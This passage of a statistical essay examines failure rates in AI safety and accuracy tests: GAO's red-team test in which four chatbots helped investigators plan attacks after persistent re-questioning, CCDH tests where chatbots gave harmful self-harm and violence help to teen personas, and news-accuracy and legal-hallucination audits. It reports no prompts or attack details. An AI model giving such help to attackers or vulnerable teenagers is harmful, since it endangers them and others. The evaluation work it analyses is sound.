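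GAO called information viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided." To judge this, investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted outside experts, including a bomb squad commander and a specialist from the electricity industry. They did not carry out any part of an attack, and they did not check some steps because of safety and time constraints. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) notes that some of the information was wrong, and that GAO called the plans "largely viable".

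### Four out of four, and three out of 325

Four failures in four tests give an exact 95% interval from about 40% to 100%. The lower limit is the failure rate at which four failures in a row would happen 2.5% of the time:

$$p^4 = 0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/4} \approx 0.398$$

This interval estimates how often similar attempts would succeed if GAO repeated them. Even if only half of such attempts succeeded, four in a row would succeed one time in sixteen. The interval doesn't apply to the statement that all four platforms failed in spring 2026. That statement has no sampling error, because GAO tested the four most popular platforms rather than a random sample from a longer list. For any single platform, GAO has one failure in one test, so its interval runs from 2.5% to 100%.

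Brinsa reports that OpenAI, by contrast, told GAO in a letter that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policies. The exact interval for this failure rate would be 0.2% to 2.7% if the responses were independent, but they weren't, because the investigators chose each follow-up question after reading earlier answers.

| Unit | Grader | Failures | Units counted | Failure rate | Exact 95% interval |
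|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a platform | GAO, with experts | 4 | 4 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| Test of ChatGPT | GAO, with experts | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% to 100% |
| ChatGPT response | OpenAI | 3 | 325 | 0.9% | 0.2% to 2.7%, if independent |

Both figures can be right, since a user who wants dangerous information can ignore any number of refusals and needs only a few useful answers. Suppose that each response really did have an independent 0.9% chance of being a failure. A user would have an even chance of getting at least one failure after 75 responses, and after 325 responses the chance would be

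$$1 - (1 - 3/325)^{325} \approx 95\%$$

A model that handles 99% of dangerous requests well can therefore mishandle at least one request from nearly every user who keeps asking for a day. The calculation is only an illustration, because people learn from refusals and a company can suspend an account before the user gets that far.

GAO's stopping rule also affects the rate per response. The investigators stopped soon after they got what they wanted, so most of the record is earlier, unsuccessful attempts. If they had kept using what worked, the share of bad responses might have been much higher. The 0.9% describes one search for a weakness and doesn't measure how often ChatGPT would fail once a user had found one.

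The two graders also applied different standards. OpenAI asked whether a response met its policies, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would be useful to an attacker. A response can pass OpenAI's test and still contribute to a failure under GAO's. FedScoop reports that OpenAI cited its published rule that a model should refuse if the context shows illicit intent, even when the same information would be fine in another context. A grader who sees a response without the surrounding conversation can't always tell whether it breaks this rule.

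Kevin Walsh, who led GAO's work, described a similar exchange with one of the companies, which he didn't name. Its staff had reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and said that a third got benign answers, a third got refusals, and a third got redirections towards something less harmful. Walsh replied, "We got the nefarious information that we were after." The company's shares were rounded, so three failures in 300 wouldn't show up in them.

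I would trust neither figure as an estimate of ordinary use.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic's main complaint was that GAO didn't measure how far someone could get without AI. Without that baseline, GAO couldn't measure *uplift*, the extra ability that a tool gives its user. IBTimes UK reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work.

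That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own summary. On its web page for *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO concedes that the information wasn't new, but adds that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." Testing that claim about speed would require a comparison group. For example, GAO could have given the same task to two randomly assigned groups, one with a chatbot and one with only a search engine, and had experts mark the results without knowing which group produced them.

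Anthropic's objection is strong against any claim about how much danger the chatbots add, but weaker against the claim that their safeguards failed. The companies intend their products to refuse help with attacks, so a product that gives such help has failed by that standard, even if a library would have been just as useful.

Anthropic also said the test had too few trials and did not support comparisons between platforms. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed on both points and accepted that the results captured a single point in time.

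OpenAI questioned how much of each plan had come from the chatbot. The investigators had put the plans together from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience, and OpenAI asked GAO to separate these. GAO referred to further information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. This only partly answers the objection, because if an investigator with relevant experience filled the gaps, the test measured what the chatbot and the investigator could do together. A novice might have got less from the same answers.

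All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. In a statement published in Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had also rerun the requests on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop adds that the newer model refused the prompts behind all three responses that OpenAI had judged bad.

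Three refusals out of three give an exact interval of 29% to 100% for the refusal rate, so this is little evidence even about those kinds of prompt. A bigger problem with the replay is that GAO's investigators had fitted their questions to the older model's answers, and would have tried something else if the newer model had refused. The prewritten prompts had failed in the original test too. To show that the newer model resists this kind of user, OpenAI would need to let new investigators adapt their questions to it.

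SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that its moderation policies treat the paid American accounts GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign accounts. If so, GAO's result for Grok may not apply to people using it for free.

Outsiders can't settle these disputes by repeating the test, because GAO has withheld its prompts and methods. Walsh told Cybernews that staff had debated whether to publish the work at all (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says Anthropic asked GAO for any further detail it could share, so that the company could reproduce the results. GAO could share the prompts privately with each company, which would allow them to do this without giving attackers a guide.

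### "Fake Friend": 60 prompts, 1,200 responses

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) had tested ChatGPT a year earlier, in the summer of 2025. Its *Fake Friend* (2025) combines two tests that are easy to confuse.

For one of the CCDH tests, researchers opened free ChatGPT accounts for three invented American 13-year-olds. One was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, one was fixated on losing weight, and one wanted to impress friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona and talked with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for up to two hours. They followed up on the chatbot's suggestions and kept going when it refused. It gave harmful answers to all three personas, and to two of them within two minutes.

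For the other test, CCDH sent the same 60 prompts to OpenAI's API, which software developers use to access its models. It sent each prompt 20 times, labelled all 1,200 responses by hand, and marked 638 of them (53%) as harmful. The headline rate therefore comes from the API, not from the teenagers' accounts, where the app may apply different instructions and filters.

If the unit is the persona, the failure rate is three out of three, with an interval of 29% to 100%. If it is the API response, the rate is 53%, and treating the 1,200 responses as independent gives an interval of 50% to 56%. But responses to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, as did Medicare's answers to the same question. A standard formula gives the effective sample size:

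$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number per prompt, and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If *ρ* is 0, the effective sample size is 1,200. If *ρ* is 0.5, the responses give as much information as about 114 independent ones, and the interval widens to 44% to 62%. If all responses to the same prompt have the same result, *ρ* is 1, the effective sample size is 60, and the interval is about 40% to 66%. These intervals also assume that the 60 prompts are a random sample of a larger set, but CCDH wrote them to reflect the known interests and behaviour of vulnerable teenagers.

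Repeating the prompts was still worthwhile, because 20 responses per prompt are enough to distinguish between very different patterns of failure that would each average 53%. ChatGPT could have failed every time on 32 of the prompts and never on the other 28, or it could have failed about half the time on every prompt. In the second case, a teenager who sent the same question four times would have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

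The rate also varied by topic. *Fake friend*, Altiorem's summary of the research, gives 66% for eating disorders, the highest of the three topics. Each topic had 400 responses, so the other two must have averaged about 47%.

CCDH's researchers both wrote the prompts and graded the answers. They counted an answer as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. They recorded warnings separately, so an answer with a warning could still count as a failure. A stricter or more lenient grader would have got a different rate, though probably not a very low one. If the graders had missed 10% of harmful answers and wrongly marked 10% of acceptable ones as harmful, the corrected rate would be 54%. If they had caught 95% of harmful answers but wrongly marked 20% of acceptable ones, it would be 44%.

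As an outside check, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations with the personas. Its story, carried by PBS, said ChatGPT typically gave warnings and then provided detailed, personalised plans for harmful behaviour. OpenAI replied that it was still working on how the chatbot identifies and responds to sensitive situations, as Global News also reported.

### Ten chatbots and a teenager planning violence

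CCDH later worked with CNN to test ten chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, and collected more than 700 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). CCDH and CNN published the results on 11 March 2026.

The prompts covered a range of violent attacks, including some on schools and politicians. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, says the researchers included clues to the user's motives so that a chatbot could take them into account. According to CCDH's summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, the researchers then asked about targets and weapons. A chatbot that answered had already been given signs that the user might be dangerous, which makes these failures harder to excuse than answering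 the same question without context.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped the user plan violent attacks in more than half of their responses. Perplexity and Meta AI helped almost every time. Claude and My AI refused most of the time. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only Claude reliably discouraged the user. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

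*New Report Finds Most Major Chatbots Aided Teens in Planning Violent Attacks*, an automated news summary from Particle.news, reports that overall about 75% of responses helped and about 12% discouraged violence. If no response did both, about 13% did neither. The failure rate would be about 75% if failure means giving help, and about 88% if it means anything short of discouragement. The summary also mentions 18 scenarios and says that companies responded with quick fixes.

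The ten chatbots gave just over 700 responses, or about 70 each. If a chatbot helped in half of its 70 responses, the exact 95% confidence interval would be 38% to 62%. If its responses within each scenario always agreed, the effective sample size would be 18, and the interval would widen to 26% to 74%. A 50% cutoff therefore does not reliably separate chatbots with middling rates. This uncertainty matters less at the extremes, since a chatbot that helps almost every time is clearly different from one that usually refuses.

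CCDH argued from this spread that effective safeguards exist and that most companies choose not to use them. The inference is reasonable up to a point. The BMW in the West Virginia tests similarly showed that a diesel car could mostly meet the emissions limit on the road. But Claude also gave GAO's investigators viable information a few months later. CCDH and CNN used planned scenarios, while GAO's investigators could spend hours looking for a way past each refusal. A chatbot can do well in the first kind of test and fail the second, so CCDH's ranking may not predict which chatbot would keep refusing a determined adult the longest.

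### From a conditional rate to a rate across all use

Most people never ask a chatbot to help them plan an attack, and most messages have nothing to do with self-harm. To find how often a kind of failure occurs across all use, multiply the conditional failure rate by the share of use that consists of such requests:

$$P(\text{request of this kind and failure}) = P(\text{request of this kind}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{request of this kind})$$

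In the pharmacy example, a tenth of the answers concerned drug interactions, and 15% of those were wrong. Wrong answers about drug interactions therefore made up 1.5% of all answers.

OpenAI gave a figure for the first term for ChatGPT in October 2025. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people a week.

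If the 53% rate of harmful answers in "Fake Friend" applied to the 0.05% of messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, about 0.027% of all messages, or one in 3,800, would show those signs and get a harmful answer. Out of every billion messages, 500,000 would show signs of suicidal thoughts, and about 266,000 of those would get a harmful answer.

This product is only a rough bound, mainly because the two figures describe different messages. CCDH's prompts asked for dangerous information or help. OpenAI's category also includes messages from people who say they feel hopeless but ask for nothing dangerous, and ChatGPT probably gave harmful answers to far fewer than 53% of those. If one in twenty messages in the category resembled CCDH's prompts, and ChatGPT failed on 53% of those and 1% of the rest, the failure rate for the whole category would be 3.6%. The rate across all use would then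 be about one message in 56,000, a fifteenth of the original estimate.

Other errors could make the estimate too low. OpenAI's category would miss a dangerous question from a teenager who gives no sign of suicidal thoughts. It also excludes eating disorders and drugs, the subjects of two thirds of CCDH's prompts. So one in 3,800 may be too high an estimate for harmful answers to messages that show suicidal thoughts, but it is not an upper limit for harmful advice in general.

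The figures also come from different systems and populations. CCDH tested GPT-4o through the API with prompts written for teenage personas, while OpenAI's estimate covered users of all ages, after GPT-5 had become the default model in ChatGPT.

Even if ChatGPT gave a harmful answer to every message in OpenAI's category, those answers would follow only 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000. But this figure depends on OpenAI having counted the messages correctly, which is hard when they are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary messages would produce a share of 0.05% even if nobody had mentioned suicide. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations can change the figures considerably.

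CCDH's 53% is a rate per response, so multiplying it by the 0.15% of users would not show how many of them get a harmful answer. A user who sends several such messages has several chances of getting one. Measuring a rate per user would require following real users, or realistic simulated ones, through whole conversations.

Converting GAO's result into a failure rate across all users would require an estimate of how many people try to plan attacks with a chatbot. Even then, the rate could be a poor measure of the danger. Suppose one user in ten million was as persistent as GAO's investigators, and all of them succeeded. The failure rate per user would be 0.00001%, which looks negligible, but on a service with 800 million users, 80 people would have usable information for an attack.

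## News questions judged by journalists

The GAO and CCDH tests covered requests that most people never make. News questions are more ordinary. A 2025 survey of 48 countries found that about 7% of people used AI assistants for news each week. In the same year, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. The BBC led the work with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists graded more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

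### How the broadcasters ran the test

The organisers started with the news questions that BBC audiences searched for most and added similar data from the EBU. They kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering how hard they would be for the assistants. Some were simple ("Who is the Pope?") and others called for judgement ("Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"). Because so many broadcasters were involved, the organisers had to settle the list well in advance, which made it less likely to include fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

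Every broadcaster asked all four assistants the 30 questions, and the Finnish broadcaster Yle did so in both Finnish and Swedish. A complete set would have been 30 × 4 × 23 = 2,760 answers, of which journalists graded 2,709. They also graded 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters added, but the main results exclude these.

The broadcasters used the free consumer versions with default settings, to match what most users probably see. At the time, that meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked each question in a new chat.

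In other ways the test was less like ordinary use. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. This probably improved the answers, because the assistants could draw on reporting that they would usually miss. The broadcasters also began each prompt with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few people would type. Gemini often credited the broadcaster for a claim but gave no link or linked to something else, and the EBU suggests that the instruction may have caused this. Journalists noted unsupported sourcing claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's.

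### What counted as a significant issue

The 271 journalists rated each answer without seeing which assistant had written it. They judged its accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and any opinions the assistant had added in the broadcaster's name. For each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". For accuracy, "significant" meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. For example, ChatGPT told Yle in May 2025 that Francis was the current pope, although he had died in April.

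These percentages come from the EBU's published results and counts:

| Share of answers with a significant issue | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Gemini | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 37% | 36% | 30% | 76% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 15% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 31% |
| Factual accuracy, leaving out quotations | 18% | 20% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| Context | 23% | 10% | 10% | 13% | 14% |

Including misquotations raises the overall share with accuracy problems to 20%, and puts all four assistants between 18% and 22%.

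Gemini had by far the highest overall failure rate, but the lowest rate of significant factual errors. The difference arose because 42% of its answers had no direct link to a source, which counted as a significant issue even if every fact in the answer was right. Without Gemini, the combined failure rate would have been about 34%.

The title of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes all of these failures as misrepresentation. An accurate answer without a link doesn't misrepresent the news, though the missing link is still a fault because the user can't check the answer. The EBU gives the rate of significant issues other than sourcing for the six worst questions (38% to 48%) and the six best (9% to 18%). The rates for the other 18 questions must lie between 18% and 38%, so roughly 23% to 35% of all answers had a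 significant issue other than sourcing.

### Many answers to few questions

If the 2,709 answers were independent, the 95% interval around 45% would run from 43% to 47%. But each question had about 90 answers, and answers to the same question tend to fail together. When a death toll keeps changing, for instance, all four assistants may give an outdated figure in several languages.

The formula for effective sample size, used above for CCDH's repeated prompts, divides the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. That divisor comes from adding up variances. Let each answer have variance *σ*², and let any two answers to the same question have correlation *ρ*. The number of failures among *m* answers to one question then has variance

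$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

For independent answers the variance would be just *mσ*², so the bracket is the factor by which correlation inflates it.

With *ρ* = 0.1, the 2,709 answers carry as much information as about 273 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 39% and 51%. Even this small correlation has a large effect because each answer shares it with 89 others. Recruiting more broadcasters would barely have helped, because as *m* grows the effective sample size approaches the number of questions divided by *ρ*, which here is 300. The same number of answers spread over 60 questions would have been equivalent to about 500 independent ones.

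The EBU doesn't report *ρ*, but the spread between its best and worst questions suggests roughly 0.05 for issues other than sourcing. Answers also cluster by broadcaster. The share with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets, but chance alone would have kept nearly all of them between about 36% and 54%. A rough allowance for both kinds of clustering gives an effective sample size of about 280. The 45% estimate for popular news questions of this kind is therefore uncertain by about 6 points either way. That is precise enough to support the study's main conclusion, but not to detect small differences between assistants.

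### Whether the journalists agreed

The broadcaster with a 67% rate may have received worse answers than the others, or it may have had stricter journalists. The organisers tried to keep the grading consistent by giving journalists written and video briefings, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Each broadcaster's team then checked the evidence for every significant issue, and a central team did a further check. These checks would have caught many false alarms but fewer of the problems that a journalist had overlooked.

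The organisers didn't publish any measure of agreement between journalists. The usual one is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the share of answers on which two graders agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree by chance. If two journalists each marked 45% of answers as failures at random, they would agree on 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of them. If they actually agreed on 80%, kappa would be only 0.60.

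Three of the broadcasters worked in French and three in German, so those sharing a language could have graded a few dozen of each other's answers. This would have taken little work and shown how much of the gap between broadcasters came from differences in how their journalists graded. The EBU accepts that such differences probably contributed, and advises caution in comparing countries.

Agreement also depends on what graders have to decide. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, used three language models to grade 850 short answers about the news as right or wrong. All three gave the same grade to 94.7% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.915. When three models sorted 1,497 errors into eight causes, they all agreed on only 54.5%. Deciding whether an omission could materially mislead a reader seems more like sorting errors by cause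 than grading short answers, and journalists may well disagree about it more often than about whether a date is correct.

### Changes since the BBC's first round

The BBC had tested the same four assistants in December 2024 and found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers. In its part of the 2025 study, it found them in 37% of 237 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the improvement would be 6 to 22 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The results improved even though the BBC used paid or business versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in 2025.

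Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions, though, because the second list contained fewer fast-moving stories. The rate of significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Gemini's rate fell from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT's and Perplexity's didn't improve.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published a 2026 round. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a similar project. Its staff put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded repeated answers by hand. Daily repetition can show that a chatbot changes its answer, which the EBU's single round could not. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that none of the chatbots repeated the main misinformation on the more sensitive civic questions, but some gave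 outdated figures or presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as applying everywhere.

### NewsGuard's false claims

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, maintains a catalogue of false claims and for each audit picks ten that are spreading online. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* describes three prompts for each claim. In the neutral prompt, the user asks whether the claim is true. In the leading prompt, the user assumes it is true and asks for details. In the malicious prompt, the user wants help spreading it, for example as a news story. An answer fails if it repeats the claim as fact, or repeats it with only a warning to be cautious.

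In June 2025 the company tested 11 chatbots, which gave 330 answers. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that 94 of these (28%) contained false information, 38 (12%) gave no answer to the question, and 198 (60%) debunked the claim. At the time, NewsGuard counted the first two groups together as a "fail rate" of 40%. Two months later it put the share with false information in its headline instead, and NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) announced a rise from 18% to 35%. The same data support other headlines:

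| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim (the remainder) | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |
| Fail rate under the earlier definition | 49% | 35% |

The chatbots had improved by the earlier definition. They told users the truth more often but also repeated falsehoods more often, because they had stopped declining to answer. Whether they got better or worse depends on the measure, and anyone who thinks a falsehood does much more harm than a refusal has reason to prefer NewsGuard's headline measure.

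In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). This is the most recent rate on NewsGuard's public pages. NewsGuard repeated the audit in May but didn't give the rate there.

These rates vary a lot from one round to the next. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a false information rate of 20%, 8 points lower than in June. A different choice of claims could explain the drop, because each audit covers only ten claims, with 33 answers to each. The drop would be a clear improvement if the 330 answers in each month were independent, but if the correlation between answers to the same claim (*ρ*) is 0.1, the effective sample size is about 79. The interval for June then runs from 18% to 38%, which includes the July rate.

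Each chatbot's rate comes from 30 answers. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* lists the results for August 2025. Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers, Gemini in 17% and Inflection's chatbot in 57%. The exact intervals, again assuming independence, are 2% to 27%, 6% to 35%, and 37% to 75%. Thirty answers are therefore enough to distinguish Claude from Inflection's chatbot, but not from Gemini. Gemini came second here and last in the EBU's test. NewsGuard checked for false claims, so an answer didn't fail for lack of a link.

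### Weighting the prompts by use

NewsGuard tests chatbots with equal numbers of neutral, leading and malicious prompts, and the overall failure rate depends heavily on that mix. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, tested the free version of Le Chat, a French chatbot. In English, it repeated false claims about the Iran war in response to 1 of 10 neutral prompts, 6 of 10 leading prompts and 8 of 10 malicious prompts. The overall rate was 15 out of 30, or 50%.

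To estimate a rate for a different mix of users, multiply each rate by the share of prompts of that kind and add the results:

$$\text{rate} = 0.1\,w_{\text{neutral}} + 0.6\,w_{\text{leading}} + 0.8\,w_{\text{malicious}}$$

The last three mixes below are guesses, because the real one is unknown.

| Neutral | Leading | Malicious | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 60% | 35% | 5% | 31% |
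| 80% | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| 90% | 9% | 1% | 15% |

If nine in ten people ask neutrally, the weighted failure rate is 15%, less than a third of the headline figure. That estimate isn't reliable either, because most of it depends on the neutral prompts, where one failure in ten gives an exact confidence interval from 0.3% to 45%. That uncertainty alone would allow a weighted rate from 6% to 46%. An audit meant to estimate ordinary use would need far more neutral prompts.

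NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts by saying that real people use chatbots in these ways. That is a good reason to test them, but not to give them equal weight. The malicious prompts also measure a different harm. Someone who asks for a fake news story and gets one hasn't been misled, though the story's readers may be. Separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, as in the Le Chat audit, are more useful than the average.

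In July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots a neutral and a leading question, but no malicious ones, about each of 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such queries are "rare" and don't represent normal use. The objection is fair if the result is treated as a rate across all news questions. It would also apply to the reweighted Le Chat figures, since every prompt behind them concerns a false claim.

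### How benchmark scores compare

SimpleQA, a benchmark from OpenAI, consists of short factual questions with one right answer each. SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version with 1,000 questions, tests what a model has learned in training rather than what it can find online. When it came out in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 55.6 out of 100. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made significant factual errors in only 14% of its answers to the broadcasters, so in this case the benchmark gives a worse impression of accuracy than the field test. But the benchmark's questions are obscure, while the broadcasters asked popular ones and the assistants they tested could search the web, so the difference doesn't mean that Gemini performs better in use.

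A benchmark's scores also depend on how it treats refusals. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models not to abstain, and withdrew the scores it had measured without that instruction. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that GPT-5 declined 13% of questions on another benchmark. The model was right on 55.7% of all questions and on 64.3% of those it attempted. Its failure rate was therefore 44% if a refusal counts as a failure, and about 31% if only wrong answers do. NewsGuard's change of headline also depended on whether refusals count as failures.

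Suzgun and colleagues offer better evidence on why such rates differ, because they changed one condition at a time. In February 2026 they gave six models 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on that day's BBC reporting, with web search on. The models got 88% right. The researchers then ran smaller tests with a different answer format, without search, or with a false detail in the question. The ranges here cover the models in each test:

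| Change | Failure rate before | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Models write their own answer instead of choosing from five | 13% | 29% to 30%, depending on the grader |
| Models can't search the web | 3% to 11% | 39% to 49% |
| The question contains a subtle false premise | 4% to 12% | 30% to 81% |

Questions with false premises had the highest failure rates. GPT-5 answered 19% of them correctly, and Grok 4 answered 70% correctly. NewsGuard's leading prompts also contain a false premise, so they should produce far more failures than SimpleQA-style questions would from the same model with search. In the EBU's study, the failure rate depends more on what counts as a failure. Significant factual errors appeared in 17% of responses and significant issues of any kind in 45%, with sourcing, context and opinion accounting for much of the difference.

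Web search can help or hurt, depending on the claim. It greatly improved answers about events that the BBC had just reported. NewsGuard blames it for the rise in repeated falsehoods, saying that chatbots that used to decline to answer now find and repeat unreliable pages. This is plausible for claims that propagandists have spread widely and few journalists have yet corrected. But NewsGuard compared different claims and different versions of the chatbots a year apart. It didn't compare the same chatbot with search on and off, so it can't tell how much of the rise search caused.

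### The testers' interests

Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and the EBU is pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on this. One Canadian participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in high failure rates. Its *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor* promotes the company's red-teaming service, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and a high failure rate makes that service look more necessary.

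These interests could have influenced some parts of the tests more than others. The broadcasters took their questions from real searches, hid the assistants' names, stopped blocking the assistants and reported an improvement on the BBC's earlier result. They had more freedom in setting and applying the standard, particularly when they judged whether an assistant had misused their own journalism. NewsGuard chooses both the claims and the prompts. It offers researchers prompts on request but warns that later answers may differ because chatbots change and new fact-checks appear.

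The NPR test is somewhat reassuring, because NPR's staff graded the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks and published a result favorable to the chatbots. NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, which the EBU's study did not do. It checked whether the first page of ordinary search results offered anything relevant besides the false claim, and found that chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than search engines did. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary results. The EBU's study could have included short news summaries written by people, without telling the journalists which were which. The rate of significant issues in those summaries would have shown how much of the 45% was due to AI and how much to a demanding standard.

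## Legal research tools: vendors' claims, an outside test and a voluntary benchmark

Companies that sell AI tools to lawyers have reason to want low failure rates, whereas NewsGuard and the broadcasters had reasons to want high ones. In 2023 and 2024, several legal vendors advertised low rates without publishing any tests. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" (a hallucination is a false statement by a language model). Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said the company's method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

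That method is *retrieval-augmented generation*. The software first searches a legal database, then gives the language model the documents it found along with the user's question. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford, tested these claims for *Hallucination-Free?*. They examined LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. For comparison, they added GPT-4, a general model with no legal database to search. Vendors have since replaced or updated these systems, so the rates are out of date, but the arguments about them are still instructive.

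### A real case that doesn't support the claim

The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that didn't support the point. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused to answer, didn't address the question, or gave no citation for a key claim. They counted the rest as accurate, including partial answers that contained nothing false.

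In one hallucinated response, Lexis+ AI described a California rule on car searches as current law and cited the case that had overturned it. The case was real, so the citation was fine by LexisNexis's definition. Its product chief, Jeff Pfeifer, explained that "linked" meant a user could click through to the document. He said that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly, and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. Magesh and colleagues argued that, under this kind of definition, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against school segregation, would be "hallucination-free".

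Thomson Reuters came closer to the researchers' view. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn, the company's head of Westlaw product management, proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "error", because customers care at least as much about wrong statements drawn from real cases as about invented cases. But he considered a wrong reference in a correct answer a low risk, since a lawyer who reads the case will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

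Looking up an invented case is enough to expose it, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it is irrelevant. Dahn's argument therefore works for lawyers who read every cited case. He accepts that they must, writing that users would need to check every answer even with an error rate of 1%.

### The queries and the access

The researchers wrote or collected 202 queries and *preregistered* them, which means that they filed the list before running the test. This stopped them from choosing queries that they already knew would fail. There were four kinds:

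- 80 general research questions, such as "What are the four fair use factors?"
- 70 questions specific to a place or time, for example on points where federal appeal courts disagree
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from someone's solar panels
- 30 questions of factual recall, such as the year of a decision

The researchers pasted each query into a new chat by hand because LexisNexis's terms of service forbid automated access. Pfeifer said they never contacted LexisNexis, so the test was unannounced for that company. They asked Thomson Reuters three times for access to AI-Assisted Research, which it sold only to law firms at the time, and the company refused each request.

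Three people graded the responses. A fourth, who hadn't seen their grades, regraded a random sample of 48 and agreed with the original grades on 85%, with a kappa of 0.77. Because the sample was small, the confidence interval for agreement runs from 72% to 94%. The EBU published no such check on its journalists' grading.

### What each tool got wrong

These rates and exact intervals come from the study's published counts:

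| Tool | Hallucinated, of 202 | Rate | 95% interval | Incomplete | Accurate |
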